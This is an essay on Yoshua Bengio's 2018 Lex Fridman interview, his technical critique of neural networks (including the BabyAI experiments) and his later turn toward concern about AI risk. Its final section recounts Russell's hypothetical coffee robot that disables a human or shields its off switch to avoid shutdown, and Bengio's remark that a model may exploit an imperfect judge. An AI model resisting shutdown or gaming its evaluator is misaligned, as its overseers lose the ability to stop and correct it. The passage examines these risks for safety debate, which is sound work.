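# Yoshua Bengio's 2018 interview with Lex Fridman and his later change of mind about AI risk

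## The 2018 interview and its setting

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most current artificial intelligence. In October 2018 he told Lex Fridman, a research scientist at MIT who had begun publishing recorded conversations about AI, that existential risk from AI was "very unlikely" and "not a pressing question". Existential risk here means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio publicly reversed that judgement in 2023 and is now among the best-known scientists warning of the danger. The page *Main titles and distinctions* on his website currently lists him as scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI.

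### Bengio in autumn 2018

Bengio had been a professor at the Université de Montréal since 1993 and was the founder and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Stanford HAI's *Yoshua Bengio* describes Mila as the world's largest university-based research group in deep learning, and Bengio as the computer scientist who gained the most new citations in 2018. The episode notes of the Lex Fridman Podcast give his total citations as 139,000 and name him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun as the three people most responsible for the advance of deep learning.

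The three men shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Bengio did not yet hold it when he spoke to Fridman, because ACM, the association that gives the prize, announced it on 27 March 2019, five months after the episode came out (ACM, 2019).

Hinton had by then gone to Google and LeCun to Facebook, but Bengio stayed at his university. RealClearPolicy's *AI Pioneer* (2019), an extract from an interview in *Nature*, counts him among the few leading figures in machine learning who had remained in academia full time. However, *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future* (Knight, 2018) notes that he had cofounded Element AI, a company that helped large firms apply AI research, in 2016. A salary from a technology giant cannot explain his lack of alarm about extinction, but attachment to his field or his start-up might.

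Bengio was also concerned about harm from AI. In December 2018, two months after the podcast, he presented the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines for AI, at NeurIPS, the main conference in his field.

### How the systems of 2018 learned

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and adjustable numbers called parameters set the strength of the connections between units. Training means running data through the network, measuring how far the output falls short of the training objective (the quantity that training pushes the network to improve), and changing every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many millions of these changes, the network may recognise faces or translate sentences, although nobody wrote rules for either task.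 A network with many layers is called "deep", which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

The kinds of learning differ in what the network learns from. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, Martin Ford illustrated supervised learning with photographs of dogs. People label many thousands of pictures "Dog" or "No Dog", and the network adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. Ford estimated that this method accounted for perhaps 95 percent of practical applications. In unsupervised learning, the network has to find structure in raw images, sound or text without labels. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds, much as a dog gets a treat for sitting. This method needs an enormous number of attempts, so researchers used it mainly for games and for tasks that a computer could simulate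 at high speed.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in some environment, as a chess program does and a photo-sorting program does not. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The fear of this chiefly concerns agents, which pursue goals and might obstruct people who try to stop them. Most versions of the fear also assume human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual tasks.

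In October 2018, AI's most famous success was AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016. AlphaGo relied on reinforcement learning, and Bengio told Fridman that Google was "not making money on this right now". Machine translation had improved greatly through supervised training on millions of documents that already existed in two languages. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real photographs, could produce convincing pictures of faces. Bengio said GANs and reinforcement learning were the two most popular subjects at Mila, though reinforcement learning had been almost absent from Montreal two or three years earlier.

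The language models that would later matter most had only just begun to appear. In June 2018 OpenAI published the first GPT, which had 117 million parameters and learned by predicting the next word in several thousand books. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion parameters. Google researchers released BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, on 11 October 2018, nine days before the podcast appeared. Neither Bengio nor Fridman mentions GPT or BERT. Fridman's example of a current network that handles sequences is the LSTM, an older design that models like GPT and BERT would soon displace.

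### The argument about AI risk

By 2018 people had been arguing publicly for about four years over whether AI threatened human survival. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a careful case for taking the danger seriously. Ford's book for Packt explains the main worry. A machine that reached human level would probably soon exceed it, perhaps just through better hardware. It might improve faster still if it began designing better versions of itself, each more capable of designing the next. People could then face a system far more capable than themselves whose actions did not serve their interests.

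The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the warning to a much larger audience. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" and called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Ford observed that the prominent public figures who had spoken about the danger were not AI experts, and he described the problem as futuristic and speculative compared with cyberattacks, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons.

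Most deep learning researchers agreed with that ranking. Knight (2016) interviewed Bengio for *MIT Technology Review* in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* and wrote that the direst statements sounded overblown to many of the people building the technology. Bengio told him that he worried more about job losses and about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising. By the time he spoke to Fridman in 2018, Bengio had held his view publicly for at least two years.

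Some experts shared the outsiders' concerns, however. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, took the problem of control as seriously as Bostrom did. Many people in the field also warned about autonomous weapons. According to Ford, 2,400 researchers and over 160 AI companies signed a pledge in July 2018 never to develop them.

Opinions about timing ranged even more widely. Ford asked his 23 interviewees by what year human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Only two would answer on the record. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

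### The episode

Fridman released the conversation on 20 October 2018 as the fourth episode of the Artificial Intelligence podcast, now called the Lex Fridman Podcast. The episode listing for *Yoshua Bengio* (2018) gives a length of 42 minutes and 54 seconds. Most of the conversation was about how machines learn. The order of topics below combines the chapter list in one transcript of *Yoshua Bengio* with the time stamps in another.

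| Starts at | Topic |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Brains and artificial networks; learning from distant memories |
| 3:42 | What current networks fail to grasp |
| 6:44 | Whether data, network design or training objectives matter most |
| 8:01 | Learning by acting on the world, as infants do |
| 10:46 | The size of networks and the need for computing power |
| 12:40 | Common sense, older rule-based AI, and new situations |
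| 21:21 | Public concern about AI, including existential risk |
| 24:01 | The film *Ex Machina* and its picture of science |
| 25:28 | Whether a breakthrough could stay secret |
| 27:54 | Bias in data; moral values in machines |
| 31:29 | People as teachers of machines |
| 33:58 | Conversation, language and the Turing test |
| 36:31 | The years when neural networks were out of fashion |
| 37:48 | The next milestones; reinforcement learning |
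| 40:20 | GANs, and how Bengio came to AI |

Later readers know the episode for a remark about existential risk that neither speaker treated as central. The exchange about public concern lasts about two minutes and forty seconds, about 6 percent of the episode, and Bengio speaks about existential risk itself for less than fifty seconds of it, from 23:11 to 24:00. He mentions it once more, at 26:24, while complaining about the film. The chapter list has no entry for risk, and the exchange comes at the end of a chapter titled "Knowledge".

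No source gives the place where the two men recorded the interview, but several clues point to MIT. Fridman worked there, and Bengio refers to "my talk this afternoon" and to a conversation "just an hour ago" with Rebecca Saxe, who studies infants' minds. Saxe is one of the speakers in CBMM's *Developing Intelligence Mission*, the transcript of a meeting of MIT researchers. Knight also met Bengio at an MIT event at about this time. But Saxe and Bengio could have been at the same conference somewhere else. The exact date is also unknown, though the recording was finished by 20 October.

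### The recording as evidence

The October 2018 recording offers a check on Bengio's later accounts of what he used to believe, because at the time he had no change of mind to explain and no later position to protect. Those accounts could be affected by two kinds of error. People tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, but someone who has been through a conversion may instead make the earlier self seem more careless than it was, because that makes the story clearer. One of the fullest accounts is his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from the year he changed his mind. In it he described his earlier beliefs about the risks and about how far off human-level AI was, and conceded that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

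The podcast also has an advantage over the long interview Bengio gave Ford the same year. Ford's publisher edited the conversations for clarity, and each interviewee could then revise and expand the text, so the book is a better guide to Bengio's considered opinions. The podcast preserves his speech, with its false starts and afterthoughts, which gives a better idea of how firmly he held a view when somebody raised it in passing.

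Fifty seconds is very little time, however, and the question shaped the answer. Fridman asked how best to talk about AI safety, given that much of the public got its ideas from *Ex Machina*. He did not ask how likely a catastrophe was. Bengio therefore began with what was useful for public debate and then added his estimate of the risk, without a number. A scientist who thinks the public has seen too many killer robots may well sound more dismissive in such an answer than in a discussion with colleagues. Fridman then said that he had a few more questions "down that line", but he turned to the film and never asked what evidence would change Bengio's mind. If Bengio did not mention a point in this interview, that is only weak evidence that he had not considered it.

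The transcripts also need some care, because they were produced by software that got names wrong. Bengio describes a project in his group in which one program teaches another. Two of the three transcripts call it "BBI", and the third has "Vehbi or BVI game". He almost certainly said BabyAI, the subject of a paper that he and six co-authors had posted on 18 October, two days before the episode. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) presented the project as a first step towards language learning with a human in the loop. Mila appears as "Miele" in one transcript and "MELINE" in another, and Saxe as "Sachs" in two.

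The passage on risk also has errors of this kind. In a third transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yoshua Bengio* (2018), Bengio doubts the scenario of "an ally getting loose" and wonders "what I will be in 50 years". The other two have "AI" in both places, which is clearly correct. All three agree on the wording of his judgement. He called existential risk "a very unlikely consideration", said an AI getting loose was "not plausible to me", and said the matter was "not a pressing question as far as I'm concerned".

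## What Bengio thought neural networks lacked

Bengio dismissed the idea of an AI getting loose, saying it went against his understanding of "at least current machine learning". He had spent most of the previous twenty minutes explaining that understanding, telling Fridman what people could do that neural networks could not and what he thought researchers should change.

### Memory, meaning and cause

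Fridman first asked which difference between brains and artificial networks was the most mysterious. Bengio chose credit assignment, working out which earlier event or decision deserves credit or blame for a later result. A chess player who loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 12, and will learn little from the game without finding that move. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Bengio says that networks coped fairly well with sequences of dozens or hundreds of steps but had more and more trouble with longer ones. People seemed to have no such limit. Someone can remember a decision from last year, see from new evidence that it was a mistake, and avoid repeating it.

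Bengio also thought that networks trained on large collections of images or text had "some level of understanding" of their data, but that it was "very basic" and much less robust and abstract than a person's. Part of the problem was that they learned about images and language separately. He wanted them to learn both together, because a sentence about the world makes little sense without some model of the world, and because language gives clues about which concepts matter. Networks already formed better high-level concepts when their training pictures came with labels, which are much less informative than sentences.

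Nothing in the training pushed a network towards causal explanations either. A causal model represents what causes what, so it can predict the effect of an intervention. For example, a single switch in a room might control both a lamp and the lock on a door. When the switch is up, the lamp is lit and the door is unlocked. A program that only observes the room would find that the lamp and the lock always change together, and it might conclude that light unlocks the door. It could find its mistake by unscrewing the bulb while the switch is up, because the lamp would go dark but the door would stay unlocked.

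### Training objectives and size

Fridman asked whether the problem lay in the design of the networks or in the data. "Neither," said Bengio, who thought the training objectives mattered most. He said networks should go beyond passive observation and become agents that discover causes and effects "by intervening in the world", with objectives that reward the right kind of exploration. He gave the example of infants, citing evidence Saxe had just told him about that they direct their attention to whatever is surprising enough to change their theories of the world.

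By 2018, many of reinforcement learning's successes had come from policy gradient methods, which use rewards to adjust a system's choice of actions directly, without building a model of the world. Bengio thought that agents would need such a model to cope with new situations, but he said that nobody yet knew how to combine one well with these methods. He expected GANs or other generative models to be "crucial ingredients".

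Fridman asked Bengio twice about the size of neural networks and got different answers (9:30 to 11:25 in the time-stamped Lex Fridman Podcast transcript). He first asked whether deeper and larger networks would bring significant progress. Bengio said it was obvious to him that going from 100 layers to 10,000 would not "solve our problem". He expected engineers to keep making existing systems slightly better, but thought a deep understanding of the world would take "fairly drastic changes" in how researchers thought about learning.

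Fridman then clarified that he was asking about size. The brain is much bigger than most neural networks, and he wanted to know how many parameters a network would need to store what a person knows. "I'm with you there," Bengio replied. He agreed that the computing power of 2018 would probably not be enough for the broad knowledge of a typical adult, and he was glad that companies were building chips for neural networks. He thought that a machine with human-like knowledge would need both more computing power and a different way of learning.

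### Separate variables and separate rules

When Fridman asked about common sense, Bengio discussed the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. He thought they had failed partly because people cannot state much of what they know. Expert systems also handled uncertainty badly. Neural networks need no written rules, and Bengio attributed their power to distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing. The drawback was that a network's knowledge sat in one "big blob of parameters", whereas a programmer could change one rule in an expert system without changing the others.

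He had argued for years that networks should learn disentangled representations, in which the important factors behind the data are separate and easy to pick out. In the room with the switch, a camera records an image of thousands of pixels. When the lamp goes out, nearly all of them darken, including those that show the door, so no pixel stands for the lamp or the door alone. A disentangled representation would reduce the image to three variables: whether the switch is up or down, whether the lamp is lit, and whether the door is locked. By 2018 Bengio thought this was not enough, because a network also has to learn how the variables affect one another. He wanted these rules to be disentangled too.

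A tiny network that predicts both the lamp and the door by multiplying the position of the switch by a single parameter, *w*, shows why. Up, lit and unlocked are represented by +1, and down, dark and locked by −1. With *w* = 1, both predictions are correct. An electrician then rewires the lamp so that it is dark when the switch is up, but does not touch the lock. If training continues with examples of the lamp only, it will push *w* to −1. The network then gets the lamp right but wrongly predicts that the door is locked when the switch is up. This destruction of still-correct knowledge by new learning is called catastrophic forgetting.

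Now give each rule its own parameter:

- lamp = *a* × switch
- door = *b* × switch

Training on the rewired lamp changes *a* from 1 to −1 and leaves *b* at 1, so the network still models the door correctly. A real network has far more parameters, and training could find values that fit both rules even if the rules shared parameters, but only if the training still included the door.

Bengio did not think anyone could separate rules this way at the level of pixels. A network would first have to find the right high-level variables. He presented the idea as a hypothesis and expected it to help most with out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well in situations that differ systematically from the training data. Machine learning usually assumes that new situations resemble the training data, and Bengio called the field "too weak" in this respect.

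Bengio's example was a science fiction novel. It may be set on a planet that looks nothing like Earth, but the laws of physics are the same there, and perhaps some of the social life is too. Readers can follow the story because they apply what they already know about causes and effects. A machine that stored its rules separately could do the same by keeping the rules that still held and relearning the few that did not.

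### The BabyAI experiments

Bengio also had experimental evidence. Alluding to BabyAI, he told Fridman that the best methods failed to understand even "some grid worlds that we have built" and needed millions of examples where a person might need only dozens.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built a world of square tiles containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. An agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. It sees only the seven-by-seven square of tiles in front of it and cannot see through walls. Each mission comes with an instruction in simplified English, such as "go to the red ball", and the grammar allows about 25 billion billion instructions. The 19 levels range from walking to the only object in an empty room to crossing a maze of locked doors, where the agent has to work out for itself that it needs a key.

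A hand-written program that could solve every level stood in for the human teacher and produced demonstrations, which a network learned to imitate. The team counted a level as solved when the network completed 99 percent of its missions, and looked for the smallest number of demonstrations needed to reach that threshold. They also trained networks by reinforcement learning and counted the attempts.

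| Level | What the agent has to do | Demonstrations needed | Attempts needed with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Reach a red ball among grey boxes | 5,700–8,000 | 377,000–379,000 |
| GoToRedBall | Reach a red ball among objects of any colour | 44,200–62,500 | 453,000–470,000 |
| GoToLocal | Reach whichever object the instruction names | 125,200–177,000 | 1,167,000–1,320,000 |
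| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its position | 250,000–354,000 | 2,591,000–2,608,000 |

These tasks are tiny, and a demonstration of GoToRedBall lasts six or seven steps on average. The top two rows fit Bengio's diagnosis well, because the goal is the same in both and only the other objects differ. A network can head for whatever is coloured when the other objects are grey boxes, but it has to combine colour with shape when they are coloured balls, boxes and keys, and it then needed nearly eight times as many demonstrations. A learner that already had separate variables for colour and shape should handle the change much more easily.

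Bengio's "millions" is accurate for reinforcement learning on GoToLocal and PickupLoc, but too high for learning from demonstrations. His "dozens" was a guess, since the team did not test people. Even so, 44,200 demonstrations is more than a thousand times three dozen. The team concluded that a real person could not realistically teach such a network until it could learn from a thousandth of the data or less.

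Better teaching helped only somewhat. Networks trained first on two easier levels needed at most 125,000 demonstrations to learn GoTo, a maze level, instead of at least 250,000. Showing a network extra demonstrations of missions it had failed made no consistent difference on GoToLocal. On the hardest level, which combined every skill, a network completed only 81 percent of missions after a million demonstrations.

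### What language models changed

Bengio told Fridman that the hardest part of conversation for a machine was the knowledge that sentences leave unstated. He gave the example of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that grammar alone cannot resolve. A reader has to know something about containers to tell that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", but means the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small".

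By 2019, language models trained almost entirely on text, with some extra training on such problems, were solving more than 90 percent of them. Researchers found that some of the answers could be guessed from word associations, so the result is weaker evidence of understanding than Bengio would have expected in 2018. Still, machines had learned much more about the world from text than he thought they could. His point about labels also looks wrong now, because predicting the next word requires no labels. But he was right that language would give networks high-level concepts.

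The old limit on memory has largely gone. Current language models can take in hundreds of thousands of words at once. They use attention, which lets a network refer directly to any earlier part of a sequence. Bengio had helped invent it for machine translation with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, and the larger BabyAI network used it to process its instructions. However, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can reconsider a decision from last year only if a person or another program supplies a record of it.

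Catastrophic forgetting is still a problem, and developers mostly work around it by training on everything at once and mixing old material into later training. They have come this far without having to separate the rules.

Nobody has tested Bengio's remark about 10,000 layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers, close to the 100 he mentioned, and was large mainly because its layers were wider. He was right that more computing power would be necessary, but wrong to expect only slight gains from improving existing methods, which was his largest technical mistake. He conceded in 2023 that the progress up to GPT-4 had come without new design principles.

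### BabyAI after language models

Language models now do well on some versions of BabyAI. In tests reported in *AgentGym-RL* (2025), OpenAI's o3 completed 94.4 percent of missions and GPT-4o completed 86.7 percent. But this version was probably much easier than the 2018 game. *PriorZero* (2026) describes what appears to be the same version, in which the agent receives a written list of objects with their positions and can choose actions such as "go to red ball 1" instead of finding its way there step by step. The models had also already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so their scores do not show that machines now learn from as few examples as people do.

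The *AgentGym-RL* experiments give some support to Bengio's view that training matters more than size. The 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 completed 66.7 percent of missions, and the 72-billion-parameter version completed 88.9 percent. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model reached 96.7 percent, which was only two missions out of 90 more than o3. It had learned by acting, as Bengio wanted, but the training used the policy gradient methods he had doubts about and started from a network that had learned by passively reading text.

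*PriorZero* is relevant to his idea that language could help a machine to model the world. It combines a language model with a learned model of the game. Its average score over 18 BabyAI levels was 0.82, against 0.79 for UniZero, which learns a model of the game without a language model. The difference was much larger on SynthLoc, one of the harder levels, where UniZero learned nothing useful and *PriorZero* scored 0.96.

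Models find BabyAI harder when they have to move one step at a time with a limited view. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, included BabyAI in a set of games for testing language models, and GPT-4o scored 78 percent on it, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. Two years later Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, gave four types of BabyAI task to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still failed some of them. An explicit model of the world still helped. Claude improved substantially when it could query a hand-written program that tracked what Claude had seen and where an object could still be.

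*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that Jev completed 20.8 percent of 250 missions, compared with 16.8 and 4.8 percent for two open models. Jev moved forward on 64 percent of its steps. After the first step of a mission, 96 percent of these moves ran into a wall or an object and changed nothing, but Jev kept trying. It did not learn from the effects of its own actions, which was the ability Bengio most wanted machines to have. These three are not the strongest models of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

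The best systems also struggle with tasks that involve handling objects. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) draws on 22 test suites, including furniture assembly and the control of humanoid robots. Of its nine types of task, the three strongest agents did best at transporting objects, succeeding in 38 percent of attempts, and worst at using tools, succeeding in 11 percent.

### Reliability and new situations

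Bengio's complaint that networks were not robust has held up better than his complaint that they were shallow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four correctly on every repeated try, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent.

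Kelly and colleagues built the set from easy questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. Only eight of the 544 questions test causal reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about it. They provide more evidence about the link between language and the visible world, which Bengio had wanted networks to learn together. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

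Of the weaknesses Bengio identified, poor out-of-distribution generalisation is the hardest to judge. A model trained on much of what people have written will meet few entirely new situations, so a high score may only mean that its training covered more situations. *AgentGym-RL* reported that its agents did well in the environments they had trained in, but that adapting to unfamiliar ones remained a key challenge.

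But wider coverage cannot explain everything. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This resembles Bengio's example of the novel in one respect, because the result was new but the rules of mathematics had not changed. By the standard of that example, machines have improved a great deal since 2018. Bengio still said in 2026 that out-of-distribution generalisation lacks good answers.

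## His 2018 reasoning about timelines and existential risk

Bengio told Fridman that machines would not understand the world until researchers made drastic changes, but he did not say how long that would take. His judgement that the danger was not pressing depended partly on that timing.

### No date for human-level AI

He came closest to giving a date when he asked who knew what AI would be like in 50 years. He also said that nobody would manage to instil moral values in computers in "the next five or 10 years". In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he describes a simpler first step, a system that recognises unfair situations and predicts that they will make people angry. He thought this could be done within a few years in something like a video game, but that in real life it would take an understanding of the world that was "a long time away".

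Martin Ford pressed him harder in one of the interviews he did for Packt between February and August 2018. When Ford asked for his best guess, Bengio said it was "useless to guess a date because we have no clue", and ruled out only the next few years. Borrowing an image from Yann LeCun, he said researchers were climbing a hill and would see the hills behind it only as they neared the top, so nobody could count the breakthroughs still to come.

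He used the same image in a June 2019 interview with the researcher Toshie Takahashi (Takahashi 2019, *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*). He said that the current obstacles might be the last ones, or that ten more might lie behind them, so "it could be ten years, it could be 100 years." When Takahashi mentioned a DeepMind researcher who expected human-level AI in 20 or 30 years, Bengio asked how that researcher could know.

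This range is hard to reconcile with the view that the question was not pressing. If every year between the tenth and the hundredth were equally likely, human-level AI would have a one in nine chance of arriving within 20 years. Bengio may have thought the later years much more likely, but he gave no odds. In his 2023 essay, he recalled his old estimate as "decades to centuries", which is more definite than anything he said in these interviews.

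He also had some reason to distrust his sense of how fast AI was progressing. He told Ford that the breakthroughs in speech recognition, computer vision, translation and Go had all been unexpected. His own group's image-captioning results amazed him in 2014, and a year earlier he would have said they were impossible in that time. All of these advances came sooner than he expected, but they are not a fair sample of his forecasts, because Ford had asked whether the progress surprised him.

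### The argument in five steps

Bengio's case against worrying about extinction can be set out as follows:

1. An AI getting loose does not fit the way current machine learning works.
2. Science moves in small, open steps and ideas leak, so no hidden group will build such an AI alone.
3. The danger is therefore very unlikely in any reasonable future.
4. Some scientists should study it anyway, as they might study a meteorite strike.
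5. Public debate should concern surveillance, autonomous weapons, jobs, concentrated power and discrimination.

Bengio did not present his reasoning in this order. The second step comes from his complaints about *Ex Machina*, which he made about a minute after giving his view of the risk. He never said outright that one supported the other, but he did compare the two subjects because he thought both gave the public a false picture of science.

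### Current methods

Bengio had explained the first step more fully in January 2016, when Knight asked him about the idea that an AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He said that a program learned slowly, from millions of examples, and became better only at specialised tasks, and that it was nothing like a virus that rewrote its own code.

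This was a fair description of the technology. A network that needed tens of thousands of demonstrations to find a red ball was far from outsmarting people. But the people who feared extinction mostly worried about future machines, and Bengio admitted that his argument did not cover those. He told Fridman that he had no crystal ball, and told Ford that things might be different in a few decades.

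The agents Bengio hoped to build would be much closer to the machines people warned about than anything that existed in 2018. If his research succeeded, the first step of his argument would no longer hold.

### Small steps and leaks

Bengio called the premise of *Ex Machina*, in which a brilliant man builds thinking robots in a remote house, "totally unrealistic". He said that even an isolated team would fail, because science depends on a large community. He added that experts more or less know what is going on in their field, even inside companies. Fridman asked whether a company could hide a set of breakthroughs completely from other researchers. Bengio thought it possible but unlikely, and could not foresee it happening.

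Bengio was probably right to doubt that a lone inventor would build dangerous AI in secret. Modern AI has come from large organisations building on each other's work. However, many researchers could publish every step towards a dangerous system and still be unable to control it.

Small steps in research can also have large effects. Later in the interview, Fridman asked what the next historic moment in AI might be, and Bengio said that such moments were overrated. He said one more small step could be the drop that fills the bucket, "and then you have drastic consequences", because people can suddenly do something that was impossible or too expensive before. He was thinking of new products and markets, but the same could be true of a dangerous ability. If so, gradual scientific progress would give little warning.

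Openness has also declined. The leading laboratories now have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders may know roughly how the best systems work without knowing what they can do. Bengio distinguished between research and its uses. In January 2019 he told *Nature* that the dangers of abuse were very real and that "what is most concerning is not happening in broad daylight", according to Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019). This is consistent with what he told Fridman, since an organisation can hide how it uses a technology more easily than it can hide a scientific discovery. But the free flow of ideas therefore offers little protection against misuse.

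### The meteorite

Bengio compared AI risk to a meteorite destroying the Earth to show that an improbable event can still deserve academic study. The comparison accounts for how likely the event is but not for how much people would lose. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, so if the chance of extinction from AI were one in a thousand, the expected loss would be 7.6 million lives, not counting anyone who might have been born later. Few people would consider a danger of that size a matter only for academics.

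One objection is that the result depends on the probability, which nobody had data to estimate. With an invented number, the same multiplication could justify alarm about almost anything. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know the risk, but it also applies to Bengio's "very unlikely." Astronomers can use craters and observed asteroids to estimate how often large meteorites strike, but Bengio had no comparable evidence for his estimate.

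The two dangers also have different causes. Studying physics does not make a meteorite strike more likely, but AI researchers, including Bengio, were trying to build the machines that the warnings were about, so their choice of what to build could affect the danger.

Bengio now gives much more weight to how bad the outcome could be. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he said that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. Someone could believe this and still think the event very unlikely, so his conclusion could have changed a great deal even if his probability estimate had hardly moved.

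### The case for near-term harms

The last step of his argument is the strongest. Bengio told Ford that existing face recognition was good enough for a government to build a "Big Brother society in just a few years". He did not think the warnings about job losses were overhyped, and was unsure only whether the losses would take one decade or three. He also worried about people using AI to influence others, which had become a public issue after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigns.

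People could act on these problems immediately. Bengio had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on autonomous weapons. He told Ford that the letter was working, because KAIST had given assurances that it would avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He told Fridman that techniques for reducing discrimination were mature enough for governments to require insurance companies to use them. The companies would not do so voluntarily, he said, because their predictions might become less accurate.

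Bengio's lack of concern about extinction did not come from a general faith in the industry. He told Ford that there was "a role for regulation everywhere" and that he did not trust companies to act alone, because they mainly wanted to maximise profits. He also wanted international rules.

His ranking depended on the idea that public attention is limited. He suspected that fears of superintelligence were drawing it away from problems that governments could already tackle. This may well have been true in 2018, when films and Elon Musk's remarks so strongly influenced the discussion. But putting off work on the later danger is safe only if there will be enough time to prepare for it. Nobody knew how long it would take to make a very capable AI controllable, and Bengio said nobody knew when such an AI would arrive.

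### How typical the interview was

Bengio's answer to Fridman was typical of him. In 2016 he told Knight that people "absolutely" ought to discuss the eventual consequences of AI, even though he was more concerned about misuse than a machine takeover.

Readers disagreed about what this meant. In the LessWrong forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, V_V (2016) counted Bengio among the researchers who publicly doubted that AI would soon threaten humanity. The commenter Manfred pointed out that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with an imminent danger and passed over a more distant one. But David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory who was worried about extinction, had discussed the subject with him several times and wrote that "he has moved on this issue", meaning that Bengio had begun to take it more seriously. Krueger's point of comparison was Popular Science's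 *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which mocked the "A.I. panic of 2015".

Krueger could draw on private conversations, so the comment is good evidence that Bengio's attitude had softened before 2018, though not very far. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, Bengio recalls supervising Krueger's master's degree and says he "didn't really pay too much attention" to the issue.

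Bengio had plenty of opportunity to hear the arguments. In January 2017 he attended a conference on beneficial AI. The Future of Life Institute's programme lists him on a panel about whether and when human-level AI would come, and the afternoon session was called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he named the economists' talks on the first day as his highlights, especially the data on automation.

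He was blunter with Ford than with Fridman. He said he was "not concerned" about superintelligent AI or about machines that repeatedly improved themselves, and called such scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He could revise the text, so the phrase was probably not careless. He still thought it was fine for some people to study the question.

### The 2019 exchange with Russell and LeCun

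By 2019 Bengio was engaging with the arguments in more detail. That year LeCun posted an article on Facebook in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people overestimate the threat of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion that followed. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals will have the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

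Stuart Russell illustrated it with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it succeeds, but the robot can press a button that disables the human. Let the reward be 1 and the chance of being switched off be *p*:

- If the robot ignores the human, its expected reward is 1 − *p*.
- If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1.

Pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would leave out safeguards, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. A safeguard here could be a penalty, *c*, for pressing the button. The robot would then press it only if *p* were greater than *c*, so a large enough penalty would keep the robot from ever pressing it.

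But the penalty covers only this button. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that researchers were trying to prevent this too. The force field would again earn the robot the full reward of 1, so designers would have to foresee every such move.

After asking LeCun to respond to Russell, Bengio summarised both sides. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle the gap between what they want and what a machine's objective rewards. He said it was "not clear we can for sure" but thought it reasonable to expect a future solution. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with humanity's existence, a consideration missing from the meteorite comparison.

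He also objected on technical grounds to LeCun's proposal that powerful AI systems could set other systems' objectives, much as one network in a GAN judges another's output. Bengio said such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed, the other network learns to produce a single kind of output that scores well, instead of the variety its designers wanted. A machine trained against an imperfect judge of good behaviour might likewise learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

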